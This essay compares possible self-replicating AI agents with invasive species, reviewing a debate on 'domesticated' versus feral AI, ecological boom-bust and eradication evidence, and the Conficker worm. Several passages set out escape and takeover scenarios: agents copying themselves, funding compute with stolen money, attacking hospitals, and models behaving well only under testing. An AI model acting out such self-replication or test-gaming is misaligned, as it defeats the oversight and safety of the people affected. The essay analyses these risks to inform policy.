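Boudry answered in a letter to the journal, "Domesticated, not feral", a shorter version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues that breeding doesn't require coordination, since thousands of people with different aims produced the dog breeds and crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a central programme. He also thinks AI systems are less likely to all converge on one selfish type because users with different aims pull them in different directions.

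The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that which agents produce offspring depends mainly on how well they do on coding tests that people chose.

House cats suggest that domestication depends on whether people control breeding, not on how many people are involved. Millions of people keep cats, but most cats choose their own mates without a human breeder. Similarly, an open model with a million users remains domesticated in Boudry's sense if people decide which versions to copy and run, but an agent that starts its own copies does not, even if only one person ever used it.

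Variety among breeders is also less comforting if just one of them can start a feral population. One careless dog owner can release a pair even if a thousand others are careful. Boudry acknowledges this risk and expects that somebody will eventually release self-replicating agents, by accident or on purpose.

### The July 2026 exchange

In their reply to Boudry, published on 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue against waiting. Under the principle as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Experts disagree about the danger, and some think that society could collapse, so Müller and colleagues argue for acting on the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

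They add that breeding by humans could fail because testers will judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Users who gave the system 100 million tasks would see about 100 such failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that for thousands of years breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a bad-tempered dog can hurt only the people near it, whereas a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy.

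Boudry also argues that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by forgoing a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. This is a fair objection to banning AI research in general. People would lose little from a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the objection is much weaker there, and Boudry supports such a ban anyway.

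The reply also cites the replication tests by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues as evidence that the threat is near. But those tests mainly measured whether agents can copy themselves, not whether selection has made them inclined to.

Boudry argues that language models only imitate deceptive people, and that a model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. The second claim seems too strong, because developers are more likely to release and build on a model that passes its safety tests. A model that behaved well only during tests would therefore have an advantage over one that misbehaved openly.

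Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that an intelligent agent might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that this is circular as an explanation of selfishness, because the agent would have to be selfish already. Their reply only addresses where the selfishness came from, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out a catastrophe in which a deceptive AI became selfish in some other way.

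### Would docility survive an escape?

*How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* reports that feral animals tend to lose their sociable behaviour while keeping some other domestic traits, apparently because sociable behaviour is more sensitive to the environment. Gering and colleagues caution that nobody has systematically separated the effects of learning from those of genetic change.

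A copied AI model doesn't have to grow up again, so it should keep its trained behaviour for longer than a feral kitten keeps its mother's tameness. An exact copy of the weights would be as docile as the original. That docility might not help much, because a docile model mostly does what it is told, and one whose last instruction was to copy itself could go on doing so.

If the copies began to vary, those that refused less often would probably leave more descendants. The population could change quickly. Pigs go through perhaps 50 to 100 generations in a century, and agents copying themselves at the pace of the four-country experiment would go through that many in two to four days.

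### What the two sides agree on

Boudry and his critics agree that uncontrolled evolution among self-replicating agents would be dangerous, and that people should prevent it. They also agree that breeding differs from blind selection, a distinction that Hendrycks considers unimportant. Rana and Singh find the distinction useful but not yet precise enough for regulators.

Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. They fear that evolving AI could replace or dominate humanity. Boudry instead expects an arms race in which domesticated AI systems would hunt feral ones, and he points out that predators rarely wipe out their prey. He wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents, whereas Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over all AI reproduction. Governments could adopt the ban while leaving open models available,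 but complete control would be very hard to achieve because people already hold copies that developers cannot recall.

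## Boom and bust

Some biological invaders become extremely common and then nearly disappear, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. Proposals to control self-replicating agents assume instead that an escaped population would persist if nobody stopped it. If most invasions ended in a bust, the best response might often be to wait.

Strictly defined, a bust is a large, lasting fall from a population's peak that is not caused by control measures. Strayer, D’Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*, use a looser definition that includes declines caused by people, but they warn that such declines are not evidence that the invader would have disappeared on its own. They set no minimum size for the fall, because a 20% drop might matter a lot in one ecosystem and very little in another.

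### Showing that a population has crashed

Strayer and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on booms and busts among introduced species and found that researchers used the term for very different things. Only 31 papers gave a numerical criterion. Some of these reported falls of 50 to 74%, and others reported falls of more than 98%. Only 16 papers demonstrated a cause, while 35 proposed one. Many of the records were also short, with 22 of the 54 studies of known length covering ten years or less.

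Noise in the data can easily make a stable population look as if it has gone bust. Suppose a stable population averages 100 animals, with a standard deviation of 30 in the yearly counts. Over 30 years, the highest count will typically be about 160 and the lowest about 40. If the high count comes first, the population seems to have fallen by three quarters. In simulations, Strayer and colleagues found that the usual measure, the drop from the highest count to a later low, often detected busts in populations that were not declining. Testing for a lasting change in the average level gave far fewer false alarms.

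Real declines can also be temporary. *Asynchronous declines of native and exotic insect predators reduce pest suppression potential* reports 31 years of ladybird counts at a research station in Michigan. Alien ladybirds peaked in 2005, became scarcer, then increased again from 2016 to a second peak in 2023, so a study that ended in 2015 might have reported a bust.

To show a bust in the strict sense, researchers need many years of consistent counts after the peak, a threshold they chose before looking at the data, and a record of any control measures. They therefore usually can't confirm a bust until several years after it happens. Finding the cause takes further evidence, such as what the animals ate, or experiments that keep predators away.

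### How often invaders crash

Simberloff and Gibbons (2004), in *Now you See them, Now you don't!*, looked for introduced populations that had fallen by at least 90% in less than 30 years. They concluded that spontaneous crashes were a minor phenomenon, though they had few long records. Competitors that people introduced later probably caused several of the crashes that had seemed spontaneous. Other ecologists think busts are common. Strayer and colleagues cite an analysis of introduced birds in which populations often fell by at least 90% within ten years of their peak.

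Some long records show frequent collapses. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg (2022), in *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*, describe a 40-year record of American signal crayfish in 44 Swedish lakes. About 41% of the populations collapsed, after 10.8 years on average, and did not recover. But booms can also last. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* reports that the non-native crustacean *Cercopagis pengoi* has been abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s.

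The highest estimate comes from native species. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* (Oro and Tirabassi, 2026) analysed 40 years of counts of 47 waterbird species that had recolonised 53 Spanish wetlands after restoration. It found booms and busts in over 75% of cases, so the pattern is not limited to alien species. However, this figure does not measure how often populations crash, because the paper's main definition included any population whose average level rose and later fell, however slightly. A stricter category required a peak averaging more than 50 breeding pairs and a final level less than half as high.

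The crayfish and waterbird figures are also for local populations, each in one lake or wetland. A species can die out in many such places and still spread across a country if each population starts more than one new population before it disappears.

### The Argentine ants of New Zealand

The Argentine ant reached New Zealand by 1990 and spread widely. In 2002, officials expected that controlling it could eventually cost NZ$68 million a year. In 2011, Meghan Cooling and colleagues at Victoria University of Wellington revisited 150 places where people had recorded the ants between 1990 and 2008. Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand* reported that the ants had vanished from 60 of them and that more than 30 others had only small populations. Cooling's thesis, *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants*, estimates that populations survived 14.1 years on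 average, and somewhat longer in warm, dry places.

Darren Ward, a researcher at the government institute Landcare Research, disputed this in the institute's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011). He argued that the ants often move their nests, that householders and pest controllers had removed some of them, and that a search has a 50 to 60% chance of finding them. At a 60% success rate, searchers would miss the ants at about 60 of 150 occupied sites, the same number of sites where the ants seemed to have vanished.

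Missed ants can't explain all the apparent collapses. Cooling's team did find Argentine ants at the sites with small populations, and other ant species were abundant there but rare or absent where Argentine ants were dense. But a site would look much the same if most of its colony had moved a short distance away. The ants probably did decline in many places, though perhaps in fewer than 60, and where pest controllers removed them the decline was not a bust in the strict sense. Even if all the collapses were real, they may be unusual. Lori Lach, an ecologist at the University of Western Australia, pointed out that thousands of other invasive species had shown no such collapse, according to Zee News.

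### Possible causes

**Exhausted food.** Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg propose that some invaders deplete their best prey, then survive on poorer prey until something else wipes them out. For example, each predator might leave three surviving offspring on average, 1.9 of which depend on its favourite prey. Once that prey is gone, each predator leaves only 1.1. A disease that cuts reproduction by a fifth would have lowered the original figure to 2.4, and the population would still have grown. With the prey gone, the same disease lowers the figure to 0.88, and the population shrinks. An observer would probably blame the disease, although the predators could have withstood it if they had not exhausted their favourite prey.

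Lionfish in the Bahamas and the Gulf of Mexico partly fit this account. On some unfished reefs in the Bahamas, their numbers grew by about 70% a year, levelled off for several years, and then fell by up to 99% in four years for no known reason. In the northern Gulf, a fall of more than three quarters coincided with an outbreak of skin disease but continued after the disease peaked. Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg chose their examples to illustrate the theory, and say that only a careful review of many invasions could show how common the pattern is.

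An invader can also spoil its own habitat. In the Yangtze estuary, beds of smooth cordgrass spread for about five years, trapping sediment. The sediment raised the ground until the tide no longer covered it for long enough, and the grass declined.

When an invader's population crashes, invasion biologists most often suggest that enemies arrived or adapted, according to Strayer and colleagues. But new enemies do not always reduce an invader's numbers. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to more than 99% over 20 years, partly because native crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones replaced those that died.

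**Inbreeding and uniformity.** New Zealand's Argentine ants probably descend from a single nest, according to *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011). Their genetic similarity may explain why ants from different areas cooperate, but it could also let one disease kill most of them. The researchers suspected this had happened, but the Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* reported that they were unsure of the cause. Low genetic diversity is a poor predictor of collapse, because many successful invaders have it too.

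The evidence is better for busts caused by a later invader, because researchers can often watch the replacement happen. In the Great Lakes, quagga mussels arrived after zebra mussels and displaced them across large areas. In the Black Sea, an alien comb jelly had already declined about fivefold from its 1989 peak when a second comb jelly, which eats almost nothing but other comb jellies, arrived in 1997. The first species declined sharply again two years later.

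Chance events can also end an invasion. *Extinction of an introduced warm-climate alien species, Xenopus laevis* attributes the loss of wild-living African clawed frogs in Britain to extreme weather. These causes can act together, and the shape of the decline does not show which is responsible.

### Recovery and the case for waiting

The African jewelfish reached Everglades National Park in Florida in 2000, stayed scarce for about twelve years, and then became 25 times as dense in a single year. By 2018 it had declined sharply. Flood, Loftus and Trexler (2024), in *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?*, compared the animals living there before, during and after the boom, using fish records that began in 1978. Two native fish species declined by more than 70% during the boom, and four others declined by 50 to 62%. Some natives recovered afterwards, but others did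 not, and the mix of species was still different at least four years later.

Recovery, when it happens, can take decades. Flood and colleagues report that in lakes where the rusty crayfish had been declining for 33 years, water plants had returned to normal levels but the snails that live on them had not fully recovered. Recovery seems to have been more complete in Auckland, New Zealand, where ant communities in places that Argentine ants had abandoned were indistinguishable from those in places they had never invaded.

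A crash may bring little relief if a later invader caused it. Quagga mussels became so numerous in the Great Lakes that the total number of alien mussels rose, along with their effects on the rest of the ecosystem.

Waiting for an invader to collapse on its own makes sense if the same species has repeatedly collapsed in similar places, the damage in the meantime is small and reversible, and removing the invader later would not be much harder. Few invasions meet all three conditions. Simberloff and Gibbons think the possibility of a crash could justify inaction only for the few species that have collapsed repeatedly, and even those may do lasting damage first. Waiting can also add to the damage. A global analysis described in *Invasive species do not destroy ecosystems all at once* (2025) found that native plant diversity declined further the longer invaders stayed.

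### The long decline of Conficker

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Later versions also guessed weak passwords and travelled on USB sticks. Within a few months, the worm had infected millions of computers. Security companies and researchers then took over many of the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, which largely cut off the worm's operators. Those addresses kept receiving contacts, so researchers could count the infected machines for years.

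*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to compare the decline in 62 countries. Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected, although the operators had abandoned the worm. Estimates of the peak vary, but if it was six million, about a quarter of the infections disappeared each year. At that rate, a million infections would take another 15 years to fall to 10,000.

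Conficker declined partly because owners installed the fix or removed the worm, but some of the decline would have happened anyway as people threw away old computers, infected or not. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean infected machines. Asghari and colleagues made a rough comparison with countries that had no such centres and found that the centres had no visible effect. They also found that infections seemed to disappear more slowly than computers running Windows XP, an old version of Windows, went out of use. Ordinary replacement could therefore account for much of the decline. But newer computers were safer partly because Microsoft had improved their security, so at most part of the decline was a bust in the strict sense.

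### Which causes could affect AI agents

Inbreeding requires sexual reproduction, so it cannot affect copied agents, although a shared weakness could still cause many copies to fail at once. The other causes have closer equivalents in software.

A shortage of servers would normally stop a population of agents from growing without causing a crash, because using a server does not destroy it. But agents that depend on a resource that runs out, such as stolen money, could exhaust it and crash. Suppose agents steal $500,000 and each copy pays $1 an hour for a processor. A hundred copies could run for about seven months, but 10,000 would spend the money in just over two days. If they found no other income, the population would collapse even if no defender acted against it. Agents that planned ahead might limit their numbers to avoid this.

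Agents could also spoil their own habitat, as the cordgrass did, because heavy use of a software flaw encourages owners to fix it. Defenders who learned to recognise the agents could cause a decline too. In both cases, the decline would result from control and depend on people noticing the attacks.

A newer agent could displace an older one by taking over its servers and locking it out. This might happen often, since developers release more capable models every few months. The total number of rogue agents could still rise, as the total number of alien mussels did in the Great Lakes.

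Agents that depend on a company's hosted model could also disappear suddenly if the company retired the model for commercial reasons. That would be a bust in the strict sense, since nobody would have been trying to remove the agents.

Conficker's slow decline may be a poor guide to how long agents with their own weights would last. The worm got no new exploits after its operators abandoned it, so its habitat shrank as people replaced their computers. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could exploit newly published flaws, so replacing old machines might not shrink its habitat in the same way. A small remnant would also be more dangerous than leftover copies of Conficker, which could do little except try to spread by their old methods, because a surviving agent could look for new methods and start another boom.

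## How much harm invaders do

A population can last for decades without doing much harm. At least 37,000 alien species have established themselves somewhere in the world, according to *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*. Only about one in ten is invasive as IPBES defines the term, which requires harm to nature. Extinction is the least reversible harm, and some kinds of invader cause it far more often than others.

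### Cats, rats and foxes

*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links introduced predatory mammals to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 species make up 58% of modern extinctions in the three groups. According to The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction*, cats contributed to 63 of these extinctions and rodents to 75. Introduced predatory mammals threaten another 596 species, 81% of which live only on islands, where many animals evolved without mammals that hunt them.

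Biologists have argued most about these attributions in Australia, which has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argue that ecologists rely largely on expert opinion when they blame the two predators. For 76% of the threatened species attributed to foxes and 80% of those attributed to cats, they found no supporting study with data on both predator and prey numbers. For 44% of the lost populations attributed to foxes and 20% of those attributed to cats, the last records could not confirm that the population disappeared after the predator arrived. In pooled counts of 14 threatened species, the species were scarcer where foxes were common, but not where cats were.

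Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reply that so few people surveyed the deserts that a species' last record is a poor guide to when it died out. They reanalysed the same records and estimated that, on average, people last recorded the native species 41 years after cats arrived and four years after foxes did, although the uncertainty range for foxes includes zero. They also would not expect a simple negative correlation between predators and prey, because desert rain increases both and the most vulnerable prey have already gone.

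Places without the predators provide better evidence. The greater and lesser stick-nest rats both vanished from the mainland. The greater survived on islands that cats and foxes had not reached, but the lesser had no island population and died out. Three other pairs of related species fit this pattern. The burrowing bettong, a small relative of the kangaroo, once lived across more than a million square kilometres of mainland. It now survives there only in fenced areas where people have removed the foxes and removed or heavily suppressed the cats.

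Wallach and Lundgren object that a failed reintroduction does not explain why a species originally disappeared. The objection is fair for the fence evidence, because farming, fire and grazing have also changed the land outside the fences. But the island pairs concern the original losses, and together the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that cats and foxes caused many of them. How much cats and foxes contributed to each extinction is less certain, and Woinarski and colleagues themselves attribute nine of the 40 to other causes.

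### Why predators kill faster than competitors

Other prey can keep a predator's numbers up while it eats the last of a vulnerable species, as lizards did for the brown tree snake on Guam. Suppose a native mammal would increase at a rate of 0.3 per year without predators, and predators kill it at a rate of 0.5 per year. The population shrinks at 0.2 per year, so 10,000 animals would fall to one in about 46 years. If the predators eat nothing else, they become scarcer too, and the mammal starts to recover once their numbers have fallen by more than 40%. If rabbits keep the predators' numbers steady, the mammal keeps declining.

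Rabbits, another introduced species, seem to have had this effect in Australia. In 1995, a rabbit virus escaped and drastically reduced their numbers. Woinarski and colleagues report that cats and foxes then declined and some threatened desert mammals became more widespread and abundant. Part of the mammals' recovery may have come from better plant cover, since fewer rabbits were overgrazing. Predators can still kill many of a rarer species when rabbits are plentiful. Foxes that broke into fenced reserves killed 36 to 77% of the bettongs, even where rabbits outnumbered bettongs 700 to 1.

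Competition is usually slower. In the standard model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s, a native plant population of size N changes at the rate

rN × [1 − (N + αM)/K]

Here r is the native species' growth rate when it has plenty of room, K is the number of native plants the place could support alone, M is the number of invading plants, and α is the amount of resources each invader uses relative to one native plant. If K is 1,000 and there are 800 invaders with an α of 0.9, the invaders use the same amount of resources as 720 native plants, which leaves enough for 280. The native becomes rarer, but its remaining members compete less with one another.

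The native dies out only if αM is larger than K. With an α of 1.3, the 800 invaders use the same resources as 1,040 native plants, slightly more than the place can support. If r is 0.1 per year, a native that has already become rare shrinks by only 0.4% a year and takes about 170 years to halve. A much stronger competitor would eliminate a native faster, but many natives have a refuge, such as poor soil or deep shade, where the invader does badly.

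Records of extinctions fit this picture. In New Zealand, 2,069 alien plant species have spread into the wild, more than the country has native ones. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines pointed out that only three native plant species there had documented extinctions (Zimmer 2008, *The New York Times*). In *Biotic Globalization*, Davis (2003) concluded from theory and data that competition from introduced species was unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss and interactions such as predation.

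Invaders can still help drive native plants extinct by eating or infecting them. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that alien species were among the listed causes of 39 of 153 plant extinctions. That count includes all kinds of alien species, such as goats and fungi, so it does not conflict with the New Zealand figures.

### Extinction debt

Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that no one has found a native plant extinction caused entirely or directly by alien plants. They argue that this should not reassure us, because competition may have already doomed many species that will take centuries to die out. Ecologists call these delayed extinctions an extinction debt, which is different from invasion debt, the introduced species that have yet to spread.

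One framework describes six thresholds that a plant species crosses on the way to extinction. First, the species begins to lose more plants than it replaces. Next, one or more populations lose all their living plants but still have seeds in the soil, and then they lose those seeds too. After that, there may be no living plants left in the wild, then no wild seeds, and finally no plants or seeds in gardens or seed banks. Some seeds may survive in soil for over 400 years, so a species with no visible plants could take a long time to cross the remaining thresholds.

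There is good evidence for the early stages. In one New Zealand study, 24% of the native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years of invasion by the vine *Clematis vitalba*. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but no tall trees. Trees may be less vulnerable, or the old ones may still be alive but no longer able to reproduce.

The argument's weakness is that we would expect few extinctions today whether the extinction debt is large or zero. Repeated surveys could help show which is true. In places that alien plants invaded long ago, native populations should keep shrinking if there is a debt, but level off if the natives have safe refuges. The surveys would also have to account for weed control, which can rescue a declining species before it goes extinct.

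### Do parasites and predators spare their victims?

Boudry argues that escaped AI systems would be unlikely to wipe people out because, in ecology, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. This is right if we count species. The 142 extinctions that Doherty and colleagues linked to introduced predators are well under 1% of the world's bird, mammal and reptile species.

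The rule is less reassuring about new enemies. Most predators and prey alive today have shared a habitat for a very long time, and any prey that could not survive alongside their predators have already gone extinct. Because self-replicating agents are new, introduced predators and diseases are a better comparison, and these have been much more harmful.

The amphibian chytrid fungus, which people have carried around the world, infects the skin of frogs and salamanders. In 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues linked it to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Critics objected that many of these attributions relied on expert opinion. But biologists were already counting amphibians at some sites and recorded the losses as they happened. El Copé in Panama lost about 40% of its amphibian species after the fungus arrived in 2004.

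A disease that infects only one species often dies out when that species becomes scarce. The chytrid fungus infects hundreds of amphibian species, and some carry it without becoming very ill, so it can persist in a stream and keep infecting the last members of a vulnerable species. Rabbits had the same effect in Australia, where they kept foxes fed and so allowed them to keep hunting native animals that had become scarce.

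In a footnote, Boudry allows one exception to his rule about predators: humans, who helped drive many large mammals extinct in the late Pleistocene. He considers this a special case because a uniquely intelligent species was hunting less intelligent animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with friendly, domesticated AI. His conclusion therefore depends on the domesticated systems being strong enough to compete, and the rule provides no evidence on whether they would be. The human hunters also had other food, so they did not starve when mammoths became rare.

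The comparison with invasive species does not show that self-replicating agents would destroy humanity. Unlike most island animals threatened by introduced predators, people live on every continent and can coordinate a response. Agents also need electricity and working hardware, which people currently supply. Agents that destroyed their suppliers would eventually stop running, but this would protect people only if the agents failed before they destroyed humanity, or foresaw the problem and refrained.

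### Judging species by their effects or their origin

In 2011, Mark Davis and 18 other ecologists argued in *Nature* that conservationists should judge species by their effects rather than by whether they are native. They gave the example of the mountain pine beetle, a native species suspected of killing more trees in North America than any other insect. But they accepted that introduced predators and diseases were a major extinction threat on islands and in lakes.

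In reply, 141 scientists led by Daniel Simberloff wrote that most conservationists did not oppose alien species merely for being alien. They also objected that a species' current effects can be misleading, because some introduced species do little for decades before causing serious damage, as the Brazilian pepper shrub did in Florida. On this view, origin is useful because it identifies species whose effects nobody has yet had time to see.

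Alien species seem more likely than native ones to cause extinctions. In 2019, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi found that alien species were listed as a cause of a third of animal extinctions and a quarter of plant extinctions, while native species were listed as a cause of fewer than 5% in either group. Assessors may be quicker to blame alien species, but this bias would have to be very large to explain the whole difference. Most alien species have contributed to no known extinction, so these figures are a poor guide to how much harm a typical one does.

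In 2005, the philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that ecologists had no clear definition of harm to the natural environment, and that some used "biodiversity" or "ecosystem integrity" in ways that excluded alien species, so that any arrival counted as damage. He also pointed out that introductions usually increase the number of species in a place. Downey and Richardson answer that this number can rise while native species decline. A meadow that gains five alien plant species and loses two native ones has three more species, even if the two it lost grew nowhere else.

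In 2017, James Russell and Tim Blackburn called some of this scepticism "invasive species denialism" and compared it to the rejection of established science on other subjects. Other researchers objected that people can disagree about invasive species without denying evidence, because part of the dispute concerns values. Woinarski and colleagues nevertheless place Wallach and Lundgren's paper in the context of denialism. The label adds little to Woinarski and colleagues' case, since Wallach and Lundgren call it reasonable to suppose that predators contribute to declines, and they published the data that allowed their critics to find errors.

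Sax, Schlaepfer and Olden argued in 2022 that researchers should count the benefits of alien species, including food, recreation and cultural value, as well as the harm. This would give a fuller picture, but it can't settle every case. Anglers in New Zealand value introduced trout, which also eat native fish, and there is no agreed way to weigh a day's fishing against a rare fish. Woinarski and colleagues give particular weight to Australia's native animals because these animals evolved in isolation for millions of years and matter greatly to First Nations peoples. Someone who shares that view may consider their loss serious whatever benefits the invader brings.

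### Adding up extinctions and costs

The 2023 IPBES assessment found that invasive alien species had contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions. They were the only listed cause of 16% and one of several causes of another 44%. If loggers cut down most of a forest and rats eat the last birds in what remains, both logging and rats count as contributors, so the shares for different causes can add up to more than 100%. It also means that removing the rats would not necessarily have saved the birds.

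Writers sometimes confuse the two figures. *A scoping literature review on the impacts of non-native species*, for example, gives 16% as the share of extinctions to which invaders contributed. Doherty and colleagues' figure of 58% is close to the IPBES figure of 60%. But it covers only mammalian predators and their effects on birds, mammals and reptiles, so neither number is evidence for the other.

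Economic totals require more assumptions. According to *Plant Invasions in Mountain Areas*, the reported costs of invasions between 1970 and 2017 totaled at least $1.3 trillion, an average of about $27 billion a year. IPBES put the cost for 2019 at $423 billion. Researchers calculate these totals by collecting published estimates, converting them to the same currency and year, removing duplicates, and dividing multi-year costs among the years. A weed that cost farmers $10 million over five years would add $2 million to each year's total.

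Many of the original estimates are extrapolations. If a survey finds that a weed costs $50 per hectare on 200 farms, someone may multiply this by all the farmland where the weed grows, including places where it does less damage. The totals also include money spent on control and do not subtract benefits, but they miss damage that nobody has studied or priced, such as the disappearance of a bird with no commercial value. Countries with more researchers tend to report higher costs, so part of the increase over time probably reflects better records.

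### What would count as harm from AI agents

A rogue population that only used other people's computing power would resemble an invasive plant that competes with native ones. A thousand agents, each on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, would take about $48,000 worth of computing a day. They might also slow down other programs or drive up rental prices. Owners could usually recover the capacity by removing the agents, but if a hospital lost computing power during an emergency, the harm could be much greater than the rental price.

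Agents that attacked hospitals, payment systems or power supplies would be more like a predator with plenty of other prey. If they ran on servers elsewhere, the collapse of one hospital's network would not reduce their numbers or stop them from attacking the next hospital. Agents might also sit on machines without doing serious harm, just as most established alien species have no known serious effect.

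An ecologist on Davis's side of the dispute would ask for measured effects before calling any of these populations harmful. For agents competing for computing power, that could mean showing that bills rose or services slowed, then returned to normal after the owners removed the agents. A correlation between slow services and large numbers of agents would be weak evidence, since agents might choose busy data centres, much as cats gather where prey is plentiful. For an attack, investigators would need records connecting the agents to the failure. If a hospital had also left a known flaw unpatched and its backups had failed, the agents would be only one cause of the shutdown. Idle agents would not count as harmful until they had some effect.

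Simberloff's side would want the same evidence before concluding that damage had occurred, but would act without waiting for it. They would ask whether the same model had caused damage elsewhere, whether the population was growing, and whether the agents could acquire new tools or instructions. Idle agents that met these conditions would concern them, as would a garden shrub that had begun to seed itself in the wild.

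One part of the dispute, whether removal requires proof of harm, is easier to settle for software. An alien plant in a meadow may wrong nobody, but an agent on a stolen server is using someone's property without permission, so the owner can remove it without first proving further harm. Evidence of harm would still matter in deciding how much to spend on finding unnoticed agents and how much disruption to accept in removing them.

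## When eradication works

Eradication means removing every individual of a population from a defined area, whereas control only keeps its numbers down. Control has to continue indefinitely. An eradication campaign can stop, but only if it leaves no survivors to rebuild the population. Some culled goat populations grow by 75% a year. If a campaign killed 99% of the goats in such a population, the survivors would restore the original number in about eight years, and the campaign would have to start again.

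### The conditions

Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien, two Australian government scientists, published the usual conditions for eradication in 1995 and also explain them in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*. They consider three essential: people must remove animals faster than the population replaces them, at every density; no new animals may arrive; and every animal that can breed must be at risk from at least one method. Three more conditions make eradication a better choice than continued control: people can detect the animals when few are left, the long-term benefits outweigh the costs, and the law and the public support the campaign. Detection is not essential because hunters could in theory kill the last animal without knowing it, but they would not know when to stop.

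If a population grows by a fraction g each year, hunters have to remove more than g/(1 + g) of it each year to make it shrink. The threshold is 43% for goats growing at 75% a year and 17% for feral horses growing at 20%.

Keeping this up gets much harder as the animals become scarce. Suppose a hunter searches 1% of an island each day and kills every goat in that area. The hunter kills about one goat a day when there are 100 on the island, but takes about 100 days to find the last one. Ignoring births, the first 50 goats would take about 69 days and the last five about 228.

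On Raoul Island, in New Zealand, it took 1,000 hunter-days to find and kill the last goat, and the last five cost $10,000 each. The campaign lasted 12 years, which gave the survivors time to learn to avoid hunters and dogs. The vegetation also grew back, so the goats had more cover and enough food to double their birth rate. Bomford and O'Brien therefore recommend finishing as quickly as possible. Hunters can also change methods near the end, for example by releasing a goat with a radio collar and following it to the others. Following a collared animal works less well with pigs, which are less sociable.

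Preventing new arrivals is easiest on remote islands. Scotland eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, but campaigns failed in continental Europe, where muskrats were widespread. New arrivals can also come from captive animals, so Bomford and O'Brien think eradicating feral cats is probably impossible in a region where people keep cats as pets.

### How often campaigns succeed

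Eradication campaigns on islands have usually succeeded. Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*, compiled 1,550 attempts on 998 islands, nearly all against mammals. They report a success rate of 88% (1,081 of 1,227 attempts), which excludes unfinished attempts and 167 cases in which the species later reinvaded. Excluding reinvasions is reasonable for judging whether the methods work, but counting them as failures better measures how often islands stay free of the pest, and lowers the rate to 78%. Spatz and colleagues also say that people underreport failures. If 214 failures had gone unrecorded, the 88% would fall to 75%.

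Insects and their relatives have been somewhat harder to eradicate. Of 672 campaigns between 1890 and 2010, 395 succeeded, 110 failed, and 167 were unfinished or had an unknown outcome, for a success rate of 78% among those with a known result. The odds of success were about eight times as high for easily detected species, such as moths that come to scented traps, as for those that are hard to detect. Campaigns cost about 2.6 times as much when the infested area was ten times as large.

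Whether weeds can be eradicated depends heavily on the size of the infestation. Rejmánek and Pitcairn studied 53 infestations in California for the conference volume *Turning the Tide* (Veitch and Clout, eds., 2002).

| Initial area (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under treatment | Average work hours per eradicated infestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 |
| 0.1–1 | 3 | 4 | 180 |
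| 1.1–100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 |
| 101–1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – |

The unfinished campaigns had not necessarily failed, so these figures don't give a final success rate. The three successes above 100 hectares are less impressive than their size suggests, because the weeds were scattered and less than one hectare needed treatment in each case. Greater effort doesn't seem to explain the successes, because in every size class with a success, the unfinished campaigns had already taken more hours on average than the successful ones.

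All these rates depend on which campaigns people chose to attempt. Suppose a country has 50 small islands, where eradication would succeed 90% of the time, and 50 large ones, where it would succeed 30% of the time. Managers who tried 45 small islands and five large ones would succeed about 84% of the time, but they would succeed only 60% of the time if they tried all 100. Similarly, in the French Pacific, about 90% of rodent campaigns succeeded in New Caledonia and Wallis, where the islands were mostly under 60 hectares, but only 56% succeeded in French Polynesia, where the islands were larger. When Bomford and O'Brien wrote, nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

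A count of successes can also include the same species many times. California had recorded 27 successful insect eradications by 1986, but 15 were of the oriental fruit fly.

### Letting the last few die out

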